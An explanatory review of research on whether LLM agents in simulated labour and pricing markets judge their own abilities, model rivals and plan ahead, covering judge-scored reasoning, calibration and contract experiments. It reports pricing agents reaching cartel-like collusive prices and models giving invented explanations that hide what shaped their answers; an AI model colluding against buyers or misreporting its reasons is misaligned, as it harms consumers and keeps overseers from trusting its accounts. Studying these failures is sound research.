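# Whether LLM agents develop self-assessment, rival modelling and long-horizon planning in competitive markets without training

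## What the question means and what would answer it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, where it reads the state of an environment, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The model acts through a scaffold of fixed prompts, memory and tools. Researchers now put these agents into simulated economies where they bid for work, set prices, trade or run a business for a simulated year, usually against other agents. The question is whether agents in these settings judge their own abilities, model their rivals and plan far ahead without being trained to, and whether competition affects this.

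*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a labour market called AI-Work, in which agents sell their labour on a freelance platform. Each round, an agent sees the open jobs and their budgets, a table of who has earned most, and who won the recent jobs. It sees its own public rating but not its own skill, and it does not see its rivals' bids or skills. Suppose an agent rated 3.6 stars has just lost three jobs in a row at similar prices. It can cut its price, move to a kind of job that the strong bidders neglect, or sit out the round and train, earning nothing now in order to win more later. The best choice depends on whether it lost because of weak skills, a cheaper rival or bad luck, and it has no direct way to find out.

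### The three capabilities

Self-assessment is an agent's judgement of its own abilities and chances of success, and how it uses that judgement when it acts. Much of the literature calls this metacognition, a term from psychology. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) divide it into monitoring (how am I doing?) and control (what should I change?). They find no agreed definition for language models, and conflicting results on whether the models have it.

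Two measures of monitoring come up repeatedly. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities of success match the actual rate of success. Discrimination, which Liu and colleagues call sensitivity, is how well confidence separates the tasks an agent will pass from those it will fail. An agent can have one without the other. If it gives itself a 70% chance on every task and succeeds at 70% of them, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence is useless for choosing between tasks.

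Rival modelling, or competitive awareness, means inferring what competitors can and will do and choosing actions accordingly. Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions for their effect many steps later, including giving up income now to earn more later. Both require the agent to act on its reasoning. An agent that writes a shrewd paragraph about a rival but then posts the price it would have posted anyway has not modelled the rival in any sense that matters in a market.

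### Why they should pay

The economic case for these capabilities comes from *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a position paper about future labour markets for AI agents. It starts from the premise that information in these markets will still be incomplete, however fast or cheap the workers become. Clients cannot tell a good worker from a poor one before hiring, which produces adverse selection. They also cannot see how hard a worker tries or whether it inflates the bill, which produces moral hazard. An agent that charges by the token, for example, already has a reason to write long answers. Reputation is a partial remedy because it gives clients a public record from which to estimate what they cannot observe.

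In the formal model, an agent has a type θ (its ability) and chooses an action *a* (its effort). The job produces a value *Z*(θ, *a*), which also depends on luck. The client sees neither θ nor *a*, so payment can depend only on the result, *p*(*Z*). The agent keeps *p*(*Z*) − *c*(θ, *a*), where *c* is its cost of doing the work, and should accept a one-off job only if it expects that difference to be positive.

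Self-assessment is useful because the agent does not know its own θ either. Suppose a job pays $100 on success and nothing on failure, and attempting it costs $40 in computing. The job is worth taking if the chance of success is above 40%. An agent that estimates its chance at 60% when it is really 30% will take such jobs and lose an average of $10 on each. Clients now commonly pay by subscription or per token, so they bear most of that risk. Zhang and colleagues expect more contracts that pay for results, which would shift the risk to the agent.

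An agent can learn about θ by testing itself in private or by taking real jobs. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting belief the agent's self-esteem, and they call the belief supported by the public record its reputation. An agent can profit from a gap between the two. If it is better than its rating, it can charge less for a while to raise the rating and then charge more. Their examples are an AI lawyer and an AI novelist, both new to a crowded field. They add that self-esteem is generally more accurate than reputation because it draws on private evidence as well as public. That holds if the agent uses its evidence well, which Zhang and colleagues assume but which needs to be tested for language models.

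When an agent has competitors, the value of a job to it also depends on their types and actions, which it has to infer from reputations and results. It may not know who all its competitors are, and a stronger one may enter the market later. For example, a lawyer paid only for winning has to estimate the other side's strength as well as their own before taking a case.

Planning matters because the agent's goal is to maximise the sum of its future payments minus costs over many rounds, with each round counting for a fraction δ of the one before. If δ is 0.95, a permanent gain of $1 a round starting next round is worth $19 now. Giving up $10 of income to train for one round is therefore worthwhile if the training adds more than about 53 cents to every later round. An agent that considers only the current round will never train, however large the later gain. An agent that plans must also notice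 when a finite game is about to end, because training in the last round gives up income for no return.

Zhang and colleagues sort all this into two kinds of reasoning. Internal reasoning, or metacognition, means understanding oneself, the task and the available strategies. External, or strategic, reasoning means forming beliefs about other participants, using those beliefs to make decisions, and learning about the others over time. Planning is not a separate category because the whole discounted sum involves it. The AI-Work study made planning a third capability. It matched metacognition to uncertainty about one's own competitiveness, strategic reasoning to uncertainty about rivals and the market, and planning to uncertainty about how present actions affect one's later position. The two papers share two authors, so the classification and the main experiment built on it come from the same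 laboratory, which is one reason to want evidence from elsewhere.

The argument shows what would be profitable, and only where information is hidden. Chiu and colleagues note that if clients could check work perfectly and for free, reputation would be redundant, and they conjecture that the market would shift towards pure price competition. The word "require" in the position paper's title is also too strong, because the paper accepts that the full optimisation problem is too complex to solve and that agents will get by on heuristics. In some markets, a simple rule such as a fixed discount off the posted budget might work well without any self-assessment or rival modelling. Profit alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has any of the three capabilities.

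### What "without training" leaves in

"Without training" here means that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are not changed in the economic environment. Every LLM agent has already been trained on text, and usually on other tasks. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, distinguish learning that alters the weights from learning that alters the prompt, the tools or the stored memory. An agent can still learn in the second way when its weights are fixed.

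Abilities that agents show without further training may come from pretraining, the initial training on text, or from scaffolding such as prompts, retrieved documents and examples placed in the context. Zhang and colleagues credited each with some of the early signs of internal and external reasoning they saw in the models of their time. They cited work that found representations of one's own and others' beliefs inside language models, which suggests that pretraining alone can produce a rudimentary ability to model other minds. But models often departed from rational play when payoff tables grew larger or games ran over many moves.

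They doubted that either source would be enough for a market. Scaffolds are brittle in unfamiliar situations, and nobody can write one for every contingency. Pretraining has diminishing returns, and it is unclear whether predicting text reliably produces strategic skill. To supply the rest, they proposed training agents in simulated markets, with reinforcement learning (rewarding actions that turn out well) and self-play against copies of themselves. These doubts date from May 2025 and rest on studies of still older models, so they are better treated as a hypothesis to test on newer ones.

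### Four claims inside the word "emerge"

People often describe abilities like these as emergent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was a kind of self-assessment. Asking a model for the probability that its proposed answer is true worked better than standard ways of measuring calibration only in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

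A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a task counts as passed only when ten symbols in a row are right, a model that gets each symbol right 80% of the time passes about 11% of the time, and one at 95% passes about 60%. Steady improvement on each symbol can therefore look like a sudden jump in the pass rate. More than 92% of the claimed cases on one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

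*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found jumps in performance that persist under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports evidence for and against such jumps, including an analysis of thousands of models that found only gradual curves.

All of that concerns differences between models of different sizes, whereas the question about markets concerns what one model does in one environment. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a looser usage that is closer to this question, in which "emergent" just means that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability. Schaeffer's warning also applies here, because winning a job is an all-or-nothing metric, so a slightly better bid can turn a losing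 agent into a dominant one.

Used of agents in a market, "emerge" can stand for four different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

**The ability is already in the model.** If so, the agent should show it as soon as it starts work under a baseline prompt, one that contains the rules, the goal and the available actions but no advice to assess oneself, study rivals or plan. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives a good example of such a prompt for a trading game. The prompt describes the market in plain words, sets the goal of maximising total profit, shows the last 30 periods and the agent's own note, and never mentions competition. The agent's results can be compared with those of a fixed rule playing in the same market, since a fixed rule cannot have the ability. Even a baseline prompt gives some hints, though. A "train" action suggests that investment is worth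 considering, and a leaderboard draws attention to rivals.

**The ability grows during the run.** In this case, the agent improves by using feedback held in its context or memory, and the experimenter compares early rounds with late ones. Rising income is not a suitable measure, because a worker's rating builds up over time and its rivals change too. A cleaner test adds a copy of the agent whose memory the experimenter wipes between rounds.

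*From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of control in repeated games against opponents with exploitable habits. In rock-paper-scissors, over five matches of six rounds each, a frozen model with no memory of earlier matches won 0.43 more rounds per match than it lost. With the full history in its context, the margin fell to 0.02. In poker, the history improved its average result only from −1.36 to −1.22 chips. A model can therefore have the record in context without learning much from it. Better notes helped somewhat when DeepSeek-V3.2, with no training for the task, summarised each match for the player. The rock-paper-scissors margin rose to 1.64, but the poker result stayed negative. With a memory model trained for the purpose, the margin reached 3.28 and the player made a profit in poker.

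Experience can also make an agent worse at monitoring its own work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that retained experience reduces repeated exploration but can lead agents to skip checks that the current task needs. An agent may look more fluent in late rounds for that reason alone.

**Competition causes the ability.** People assume this claim without testing it more often than any other, because nearly every experiment of interest includes rivals from the start. Testing it requires running the same model on the same prompt with and without rivals. Tran and Yu include runs without rivals as placebos. In theory, a lone trader in their market should order 1 unit per unit of an asset's value, and each of two competing traders should order 0.71, so an agent that takes account of its rival should visibly change its orders when the rival is removed. One small model,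 which they had trained against copies of itself, earned profits as high as a cartel's in one setting. It traded in just the same way when alone, so what looked like restraint towards a competitor was a habit.

Pressure from rivals might develop an agent's ability over time, or it might only give the agent occasion to use an ability it already had. To show that rivals develop the ability, a study would have to find that agents improve more from early to late rounds with rivals than without them.

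**The ability appears only when a prompt asks for it.** The test compares prompted and unprompted agents with the same model, information and available actions. A longer prompt also gives the model more to work with, so a fair test needs control prompts of similar length on other themes. Chiu and colleagues used such controls when they tested a prompt that directs agents to reason about all three capabilities. If the prompted agents do better, the experimenter has elicited an ability the weights could already support. That counts as "without training", but not as the agent using the ability unasked.

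How much this last difference matters is partly a philosophical question. Liu and van der Schaar ask in a footnote whether an agent's reflection is its own if a human instructed it to reflect. They answer that it depends on who makes the decisions that shape learning as it goes on, whatever started it. By that standard, self-assessment can still be the agent's own if the prompt is only "consider your weaknesses", but not if a fixed routine sets what to examine and what to do about it. The plainer test is more useful for predicting what agents will do in real markets, because an operator may never write the prompt.

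## Scoring the capabilities from agents' written reasoning

In every round, AI-Work agents fill in a reasoning field before they bid or choose to train, and the simulator shows them that text again in the next round. Chiu and colleagues used this writing to measure the three capabilities. They ran 20 markets of 100 rounds with eight language models, cut each agent's record into ten-round segments, and had another model grade all 1,600 segments.

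Before grading, Chiu and colleagues removed anything that identified the model or its prompt. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each capability from 0 to 6 based on the reasoning and actions in a segment. It graded every segment three times, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce random variation.

The rubric attaches a description or sample sentence to each mark. An agent that bids at random gets 0, and one that offers a generic plan to "diversify across skills" gets 1. A 3 requires something specific, such as noticing that a named rival keeps winning one kind of job and deciding to target other kinds. A 4 requires numbers and evidence from recent results. A 6 requires a counter-intuitive or game-theoretic strategy that the market's history supports.

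To check the judge, two people independently graded 80 segments, ten from each model. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.79 overall, 0.74 for self-assessment, 0.81 for rival modelling and 0.77 for planning. The judge therefore scores these texts much as people do, but people can also mistake good writing for sound judgement.

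### Why repeating a rating earns at most 2

Chiu and colleagues give at most 2 for self-assessment to any text that repeats visible ratings or results without inferring anything from them. The rubric's example of a 2 is an agent writing that it will focus on skill B because its rating there, 2.3 stars, is its highest. The decision may be sensible, but the agent only had to read the rating in its prompt.

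Chiu and colleagues give an example of metacognition in which an agent writes that it still has 4.0 stars but has lost three mid-budget jobs in a row at similar prices, so it must be less competitive than its rating suggests. The agent notices that its rating and its recent results conflict, and infers how competitive it is, which it cannot observe directly. Going by the sample sentences, this reasoning would score about 3 or 4.

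The rule excludes a lot of text that sounds self-aware. The first version of *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* cited an agent's remark that its 4.6-star rating in one skill was higher than every rival's as an example of metacognition. Under the later rule, the remark might score no higher than 2.

However, the judge grades only the agent's text, so a well-argued mistake can earn the same high mark as a well-argued correct judgement. The agent with three losses, for example, may simply have met cheaper rivals. The simulator stores every agent's true skill, so an experimenter could check the agent's conclusion against it.

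### The correlations with income

Agents with higher marks tended to earn more. Across the 1,600 segments, the correlation between marks and reward was 0.744 for self-assessment, 0.643 for rival modelling and 0.697 for planning, all strong for behavioural data.

It is unclear how the three correlations were calculated. The first version of the paper reports them as plain correlations, which pool all the models together. The ICML version reports the same figures as controlling for model identity, which means comparing a model's better segments with its own worse ones. That adjustment would normally change the figures. The two versions also name different judges, and the one in the first version, GPT-5, was among the eight competitors. It is hard to see how both descriptions can be accurate when the figures match to three decimal places, so it is safer to treat them as plain correlations.

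The difference matters because the models were so unequal. When the eight models competed with the baseline prompt, GPT-OSS-120B earned an average of $727 per run and Llama 4 Maverick earned $212. Chiu and colleagues note that Llama failed to stay coherent over many turns. A model that loses coherence will write poor reasoning and make poor bids, and that alone would produce a correlation between reasoning scores and income, even if self-assessment never helped an agent win a job.

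The judge also may not have measured three separate things. The first version reports a composite score, the average of the three marks, which correlates with reward at 0.699, lower than self-assessment alone. If the marks carried different information, their average should predict reward better than any one of them does. If the three marks vary by similar amounts, these figures imply that they correlate with each other at about 0.98. The judge was in effect marking the general quality of the reasoning three times, so the higher correlation for self-assessment is weak evidence about which capability matters most.

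Even after controlling for the model, the link between scores and income could still have several explanations. An agent that has just won six jobs has more evidence to cite, such as prices that worked and rivals it beat, and the rubric rewards this kind of evidence. Signs of success in the text may also lead the judge to give a higher score. Fluent text may score higher regardless of content, and Chiu and colleagues accept that the judge may still be sensitive to writing style.

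The rubric also came from the same experiments. An expert read traces from all the runs to find recurring strategies, and the first version describes the three categories as patterns found in successful agents. If the rubric describes how successful agents write, those agents will score well on it. A fairer test would apply the rubric unchanged to new markets. The number of segments also overstates the amount of evidence, because agents in the same market compete for the same jobs and each agent carries its reasoning from one round to the next.

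Chiu and colleagues rightly call the scores "diagnostic rather than dispositive" and rest their main conclusions on experiments that change the prompt. The scores show that agents can write text that looks like self-assessment, rival modelling and planning, and that agents writing such text tend to earn more.

### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

Scoring an agent's written reasoning is informative about its behaviour only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what leads to the agent's actions. One way to test this is to change only the reasoning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) did this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, using a market in which two agents set prices over many periods and each wrote plans for its next turn. The experimenters reset the market to an earlier period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding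 a price war, and let it set its price again.

Over 3,024 such trials, the new prices were higher than the originals by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. In another 4,032 trials, they inserted a plan to undercut the rival, and prices fell by about the same amount. They also erased the agent's other notes in every trial, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of plan moved prices in opposite directions. So the plans affected prices as a human reader would expect, though not by much. The data are from September and October 2024, so they describe older models.

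Under the prompt that already led agents to keep prices high, the price-war sentence raised prices only about a third as much as under the other prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though they rarely wrote about them. A judge looking for that concern in the text would usually have missed it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a stronger effect in a setting without rivals. Its agents had to move files without touching locked ones. They were told when a file's lock had switched but not whether it was now open or closed, so they had to work that out from the history. When the experimenters gave an agent reasoning written for a history with one lock set differently, the agent followed that reasoning even where its own history contradicted it. Filler text of the same length did not provide the benefit of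 real reasoning, so the content mattered.

They also found that old reasoning can mislead an agent. In some cases, an agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later announcement locked it. When the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 of 75 without them. Letting it reason again before acting reduced the errors with notes from 31 to 21. AI-Work agents also reread their previous reasoning, so an agent might keep writing that it leads in some skill after a rival has overtaken it. Both models in the file experiment were small, and larger ones may revise their notes more reliably.

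Even when reasoning affects the action, the decision may not follow from the analysis. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this in poker. Agents had to state their chance of winning the hand, the chance they would need to break even if they paid to stay in, the rule they were using and their decision. Their action contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

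The decisions themselves were less reliable. In one case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It had just written a rule to raise if the gap was more than five points, but it called instead because the hand looked marginal. Of the wrong decisions that Wang could fully analyse, a third (218) were of this kind, and all but one of those were too cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku could evidently do the comparison but often overrode it. This kind of error made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's mistakes, so the problem varies by model.

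A similar gap in AI-Work would be easy to miss, because the judge is shown the actions but the rubric gives points mostly for the quality of the argument.

Written reasoning can also leave things out, and asking the agent afterwards is a poor remedy. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that the obvious answer, in this case Einstein, should be left out, with either an outrageous or a plausible reason. Without the inserted thought, the models included the obvious answer more than 99% of the time. With a plausible reason, the rate fell to 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 14% for Qwen3-8B and 7% for Qwen3-235B.

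The experimenters then asked why the item was missing. The models acknowledged the plausible reason in 35%, 14% and 71% of cases respectively, and the outrageous one in 5%, 1% and 18%. They usually invented another explanation, for example that they had wanted a range of scientific fields. Interviews with agents after a run would be fully exposed to this problem, but AI-Work avoids part of it because its agents write their reasons before they act.

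The written record can also understate what a model has worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to infer hidden facts about a game from the model's internal activity, including a rival's strategy and secret card. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers about these facts.

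The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of the repeated matrix games, choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate of the rival would have earned more than the model did. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play. However, the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, a harder condition than AI-Work's. A predictor trained on the visible history also predicted the rival's strategy almost as well as the probes did, so the model may have encoded little more than a count of past moves.

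*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations when a model seems to understand other players but does not act on it. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or form the right beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a score based on written reasoning cannot be used to tell them apart.

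### Testing behaviour instead

The alternative is to change one fact about an agent's situation and see whether its choices change in the right way. This is much easier with software than with people, because an experimenter can restart the same agent from the same moment as often as needed. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) also argues for judging reasoning by behaviour, given the evidence that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

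Mouseli and Moayedi use a measure they call update sensitivity. They run the agent from the same history with and without a new event, and compare how often it takes a given action. If an agent moves a file in 60 of 75 cases when the file is unlocked and in 35 of 75 after an announcement that locks it, its sensitivity is (60 − 35)/75, or about 0.33. A score of 0 means no overall response in the right direction. With its notes in view, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning and 0.33 with fresh reasoning.

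The same method would work in AI-Work. A test could give an agent 4.0 stars and three lost jobs in a row, then change only the ratings of the winners. If the winners had 3.0 stars, they almost certainly won on price, and the agent should consider bidding less. If they had 4.8 stars, the agent's own quality may be the problem, and training makes more sense. An agent that does the same thing in both cases is not using the winners' ratings.

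Planning is just as easy to test. AI-Work tells agents that the game has a 1% chance of ending each round, so they should expect about 100 more rounds. If the prompt gave a 20% chance instead, they should expect about five, and an agent that plans ahead should train much less.

Behaviour can also mislead, because even an agent following a simple rule reacts to changes. Chiu and colleagues simulated recessions in which budgets fell to about $1 and the chance that a given job appeared fell from 80% to 10%. Agents with the prompt about all three capabilities trained more in these recessions. This doesn't establish foresight, because agents give up almost nothing by training in a recession. An agent following the rule "train when there is nothing worth bidding on" would do the same. A better test would keep what agents give up by training fixed and change only the later benefit.

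Pricing agents raise the same problem. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple search rule could explain how one kind of agent profitably undercut slower rivals. The rule mostly reuses its previous prices, favours those that were recently profitable, and tries only a few higher ones.

A convincing test therefore needs a change that would affect an agent with the capability differently from one following the simple rule. Written reasoning helps experimenters find such changes. If an agent writes that a certain rival always bids 85% of the budget, the experimenter can change how that rival bids and see whether the agent adjusts its own bids.

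## Self-assessment and whether feedback corrects it

Self-assessment is the easiest of the three capabilities to check, because an experimenter can ask an agent for its chance of success and then let it try. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of passing each of ten coding tasks. Its estimates are 90, 90, 80, 80 and 70% for the five tasks it then passes, and 90, 80, 70, 70 and 60% for the five it fails. The agent is poorly calibrated because its average estimate is 78% but it passes only 50% of the tasks, which makes it overconfident by 28 percentage points.

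Its discrimination, usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The example has 25 pairs of one success and one failure. The agent ranks 15 correctly and ties six, so its AUROC is (15 + 3)/25, or 0.72.

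Suppose each task is a contract that pays $1 for success and charges $1 for failure. The agent should accept a task whenever its chance of success is above 50%. All ten of its estimates are above 50%, so it accepts every task and expects to earn $5.60, but earns nothing. If it subtracted 28 percentage points from every estimate, it would accept only six tasks, pass four of them and earn $2. The ranking of the tasks hasn't changed, so the whole gain comes from better calibration. To earn the maximum of $5, the agent would also need perfect discrimination.

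More generally, a contract that pays *G* for success and costs *L* for failure is worth accepting if the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If failure costs $3 instead of $1, the threshold rises to 75%. The agent then accepts the six tasks it rated at 80% or more. It expects to earn $2.40 but loses $2.

Such an agent could learn from experience that its estimates are 28 points too high just by keeping a tally. It could also learn which tasks it will fail, but that is much harder.

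### Learning from failed contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting any. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose. The other two families showed no such trend, and several of their models were better than most Claude models at telling the two kinds of task apart.

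In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row at the $1 stakes above. For each one, it stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and wrote the code if it accepted. All earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in its context. The experimenters ran 512 sequences, choosing tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepts every contract therefore earns nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight earns an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

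The models responded very differently to their failures. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable. Capability did not fully explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

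Sonnet 3.5's discrimination did not improve. Its profit rose because it accepted fewer contracts, much like the ten-task agent after subtracting 28 points. But a model that declined half its contracts at random would still earn nothing, so Sonnet 3.5 must have had some idea from the start of which tasks were too hard, and had not been cautious enough to use it.

Its stated chances of success fell only slightly, but it accepted far fewer contracts. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. They found that each model quite consistently accepted contracts above a certain stated chance and declined those below it, and that these cut-offs implied risk aversion in every model. If a model's cut-off is 75%, a drop in its estimate from 80% to 70% changes its decision. However, a model that had learned to discount its own estimates, treating a stated 75% as an even chance, would behave in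 the same way. The prompt also told models to decline any contract they were not confident about, which would raise the cut-off.

Of the experiments on self-assessment, this one comes closest to showing it arise from economic feedback, but the prompt contained much of what the models were meant to learn. It included an instruction to keep past results in mind and a statement that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". After every contract, the models also received a reminder to reflect on their record. The models that improved applied this advice to their own results but did not have to work it out themselves. GPT 4.1 received the same advice and still kept accepting contracts. Running the experiment again without the advice would show how much the Sonnet models learn from losses alone. They also had no rivals, so competition cannot explain the improvement.

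The choice of tasks also made the problem easier. To give every model the same 50% chance of success, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore do well by judging how hard a task is for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities. Workers in a market also need to judge tasks that some of them can do and others cannot.

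An agent received feedback on a task only if it accepted the contract, so an overly cautious agent missed the evidence that might have corrected its caution. For example, if an agent is good at database work but fails two database jobs by bad luck and then avoids such work, it will get no further results to show that it is good at it.

### Estimates during and after the work

An agent that accepts a bad job can still limit the damage if it notices early that it is failing. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software bugs to fix, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. They expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task.

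All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, which at first made the two easier to tell apart. Confidence on the failing tasks then caught up, and the models ended up worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at this. Only GPT 4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without it.

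Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) ran a similar test on 100 harder software tasks. They asked a second copy of the same model to judge the work. The second copy made one estimate from the task and the existing code, others from the partly finished attempt, and a last one from the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
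|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate, halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate, three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate, after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after finishing | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Here confidence fell during the work, whereas it rose with the Sonnet models. The difference may come from the set-up, since Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work. The doubts were of little use for predicting failure, because average confidence in the attempts that would succeed stayed within five points of average confidence in those that would fail. Stopping every attempt that looked doubtful would therefore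 have stopped some that would have succeeded.

The models' confidence jumped again once they saw a finished patch. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it could not confirm the name of a browser setting that the fix depended on. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from what made the task hard. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before starting than after finishing, which fits that explanation, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

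They also asked the reviewing copy to look for bugs before it gave an estimate. An ordinary reviewer gave one small patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would drop the new field from its output, and gave the patch 25%. That patch failed too. Overall, bug-hunting reduced calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and the success rate at that level of confidence) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

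GPT only became more pessimistic in general. Its confidence fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, and a simple statistical correction to its ordinary estimates would have worked far better, with an error of 0.01. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These two models seem to have found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. The prompt may therefore bring out some ability to tell good patches from bad ones that the models do not use when simply asked to check a patch.

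All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there is less evidence on their successors. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, and an agent with that preference is a poor judge of when its work is ready. The result does not show whether newer models are better calibrated, because choosing between two pieces of work is different from forecasting success.

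Models' preference for their own work cannot be the main cause of their overconfidence, at least in the older models. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge each other's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about every model's patches.

It is also unclear how people would do on the same tasks, since Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2025 or earlier with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students, and found that most models scored well below them on metacognition. But the metacognition score averages calibration with other measures, including a self-rating questionnaire designed for people, so it is weak evidence of whether people or models would judge a contract better.

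### Tests that avoid self-reports

The percentage a model gives for its chances of success may be a poor measure of what it can detect about them, because the model may just be imitating the confident-sounding text it was trained on. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed a method from animal research. Animals can't report how sure they are, so researchers give them the chance to skip a hard trial.

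In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen, with the aim of getting the team as many right answers as possible. Ackerman already knew from a separate test which questions the model tended to get wrong. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass more of those questions to its teammate.

Many models were more likely to answer a question in the game if they had got it right in the earlier test, but the link was weak. After removing the influence of surface features such as topic and length, Ackerman found that the link was at most 0.3 for any model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect link. It was generally stronger in newer models. For some models, Ackerman could also use the probabilities the model had assigned to each possible answer, which measure its uncertainty more directly. The link then reached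 nearly 0.5 for the best model. These models appear to have an internal signal of confidence that they only partly use.

The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation were misleading in this way. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering questions themselves. GPT 4.1's habit of accepting bad contracts might partly reflect the same tendency, which Ackerman suspects comes from the later stages of training.

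Delegating benefits a team only if the team beats both of its members working alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 managed this, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. The same model learned to decline bad contracts, and this result makes it more likely that its caution there drew on some self-knowledge.

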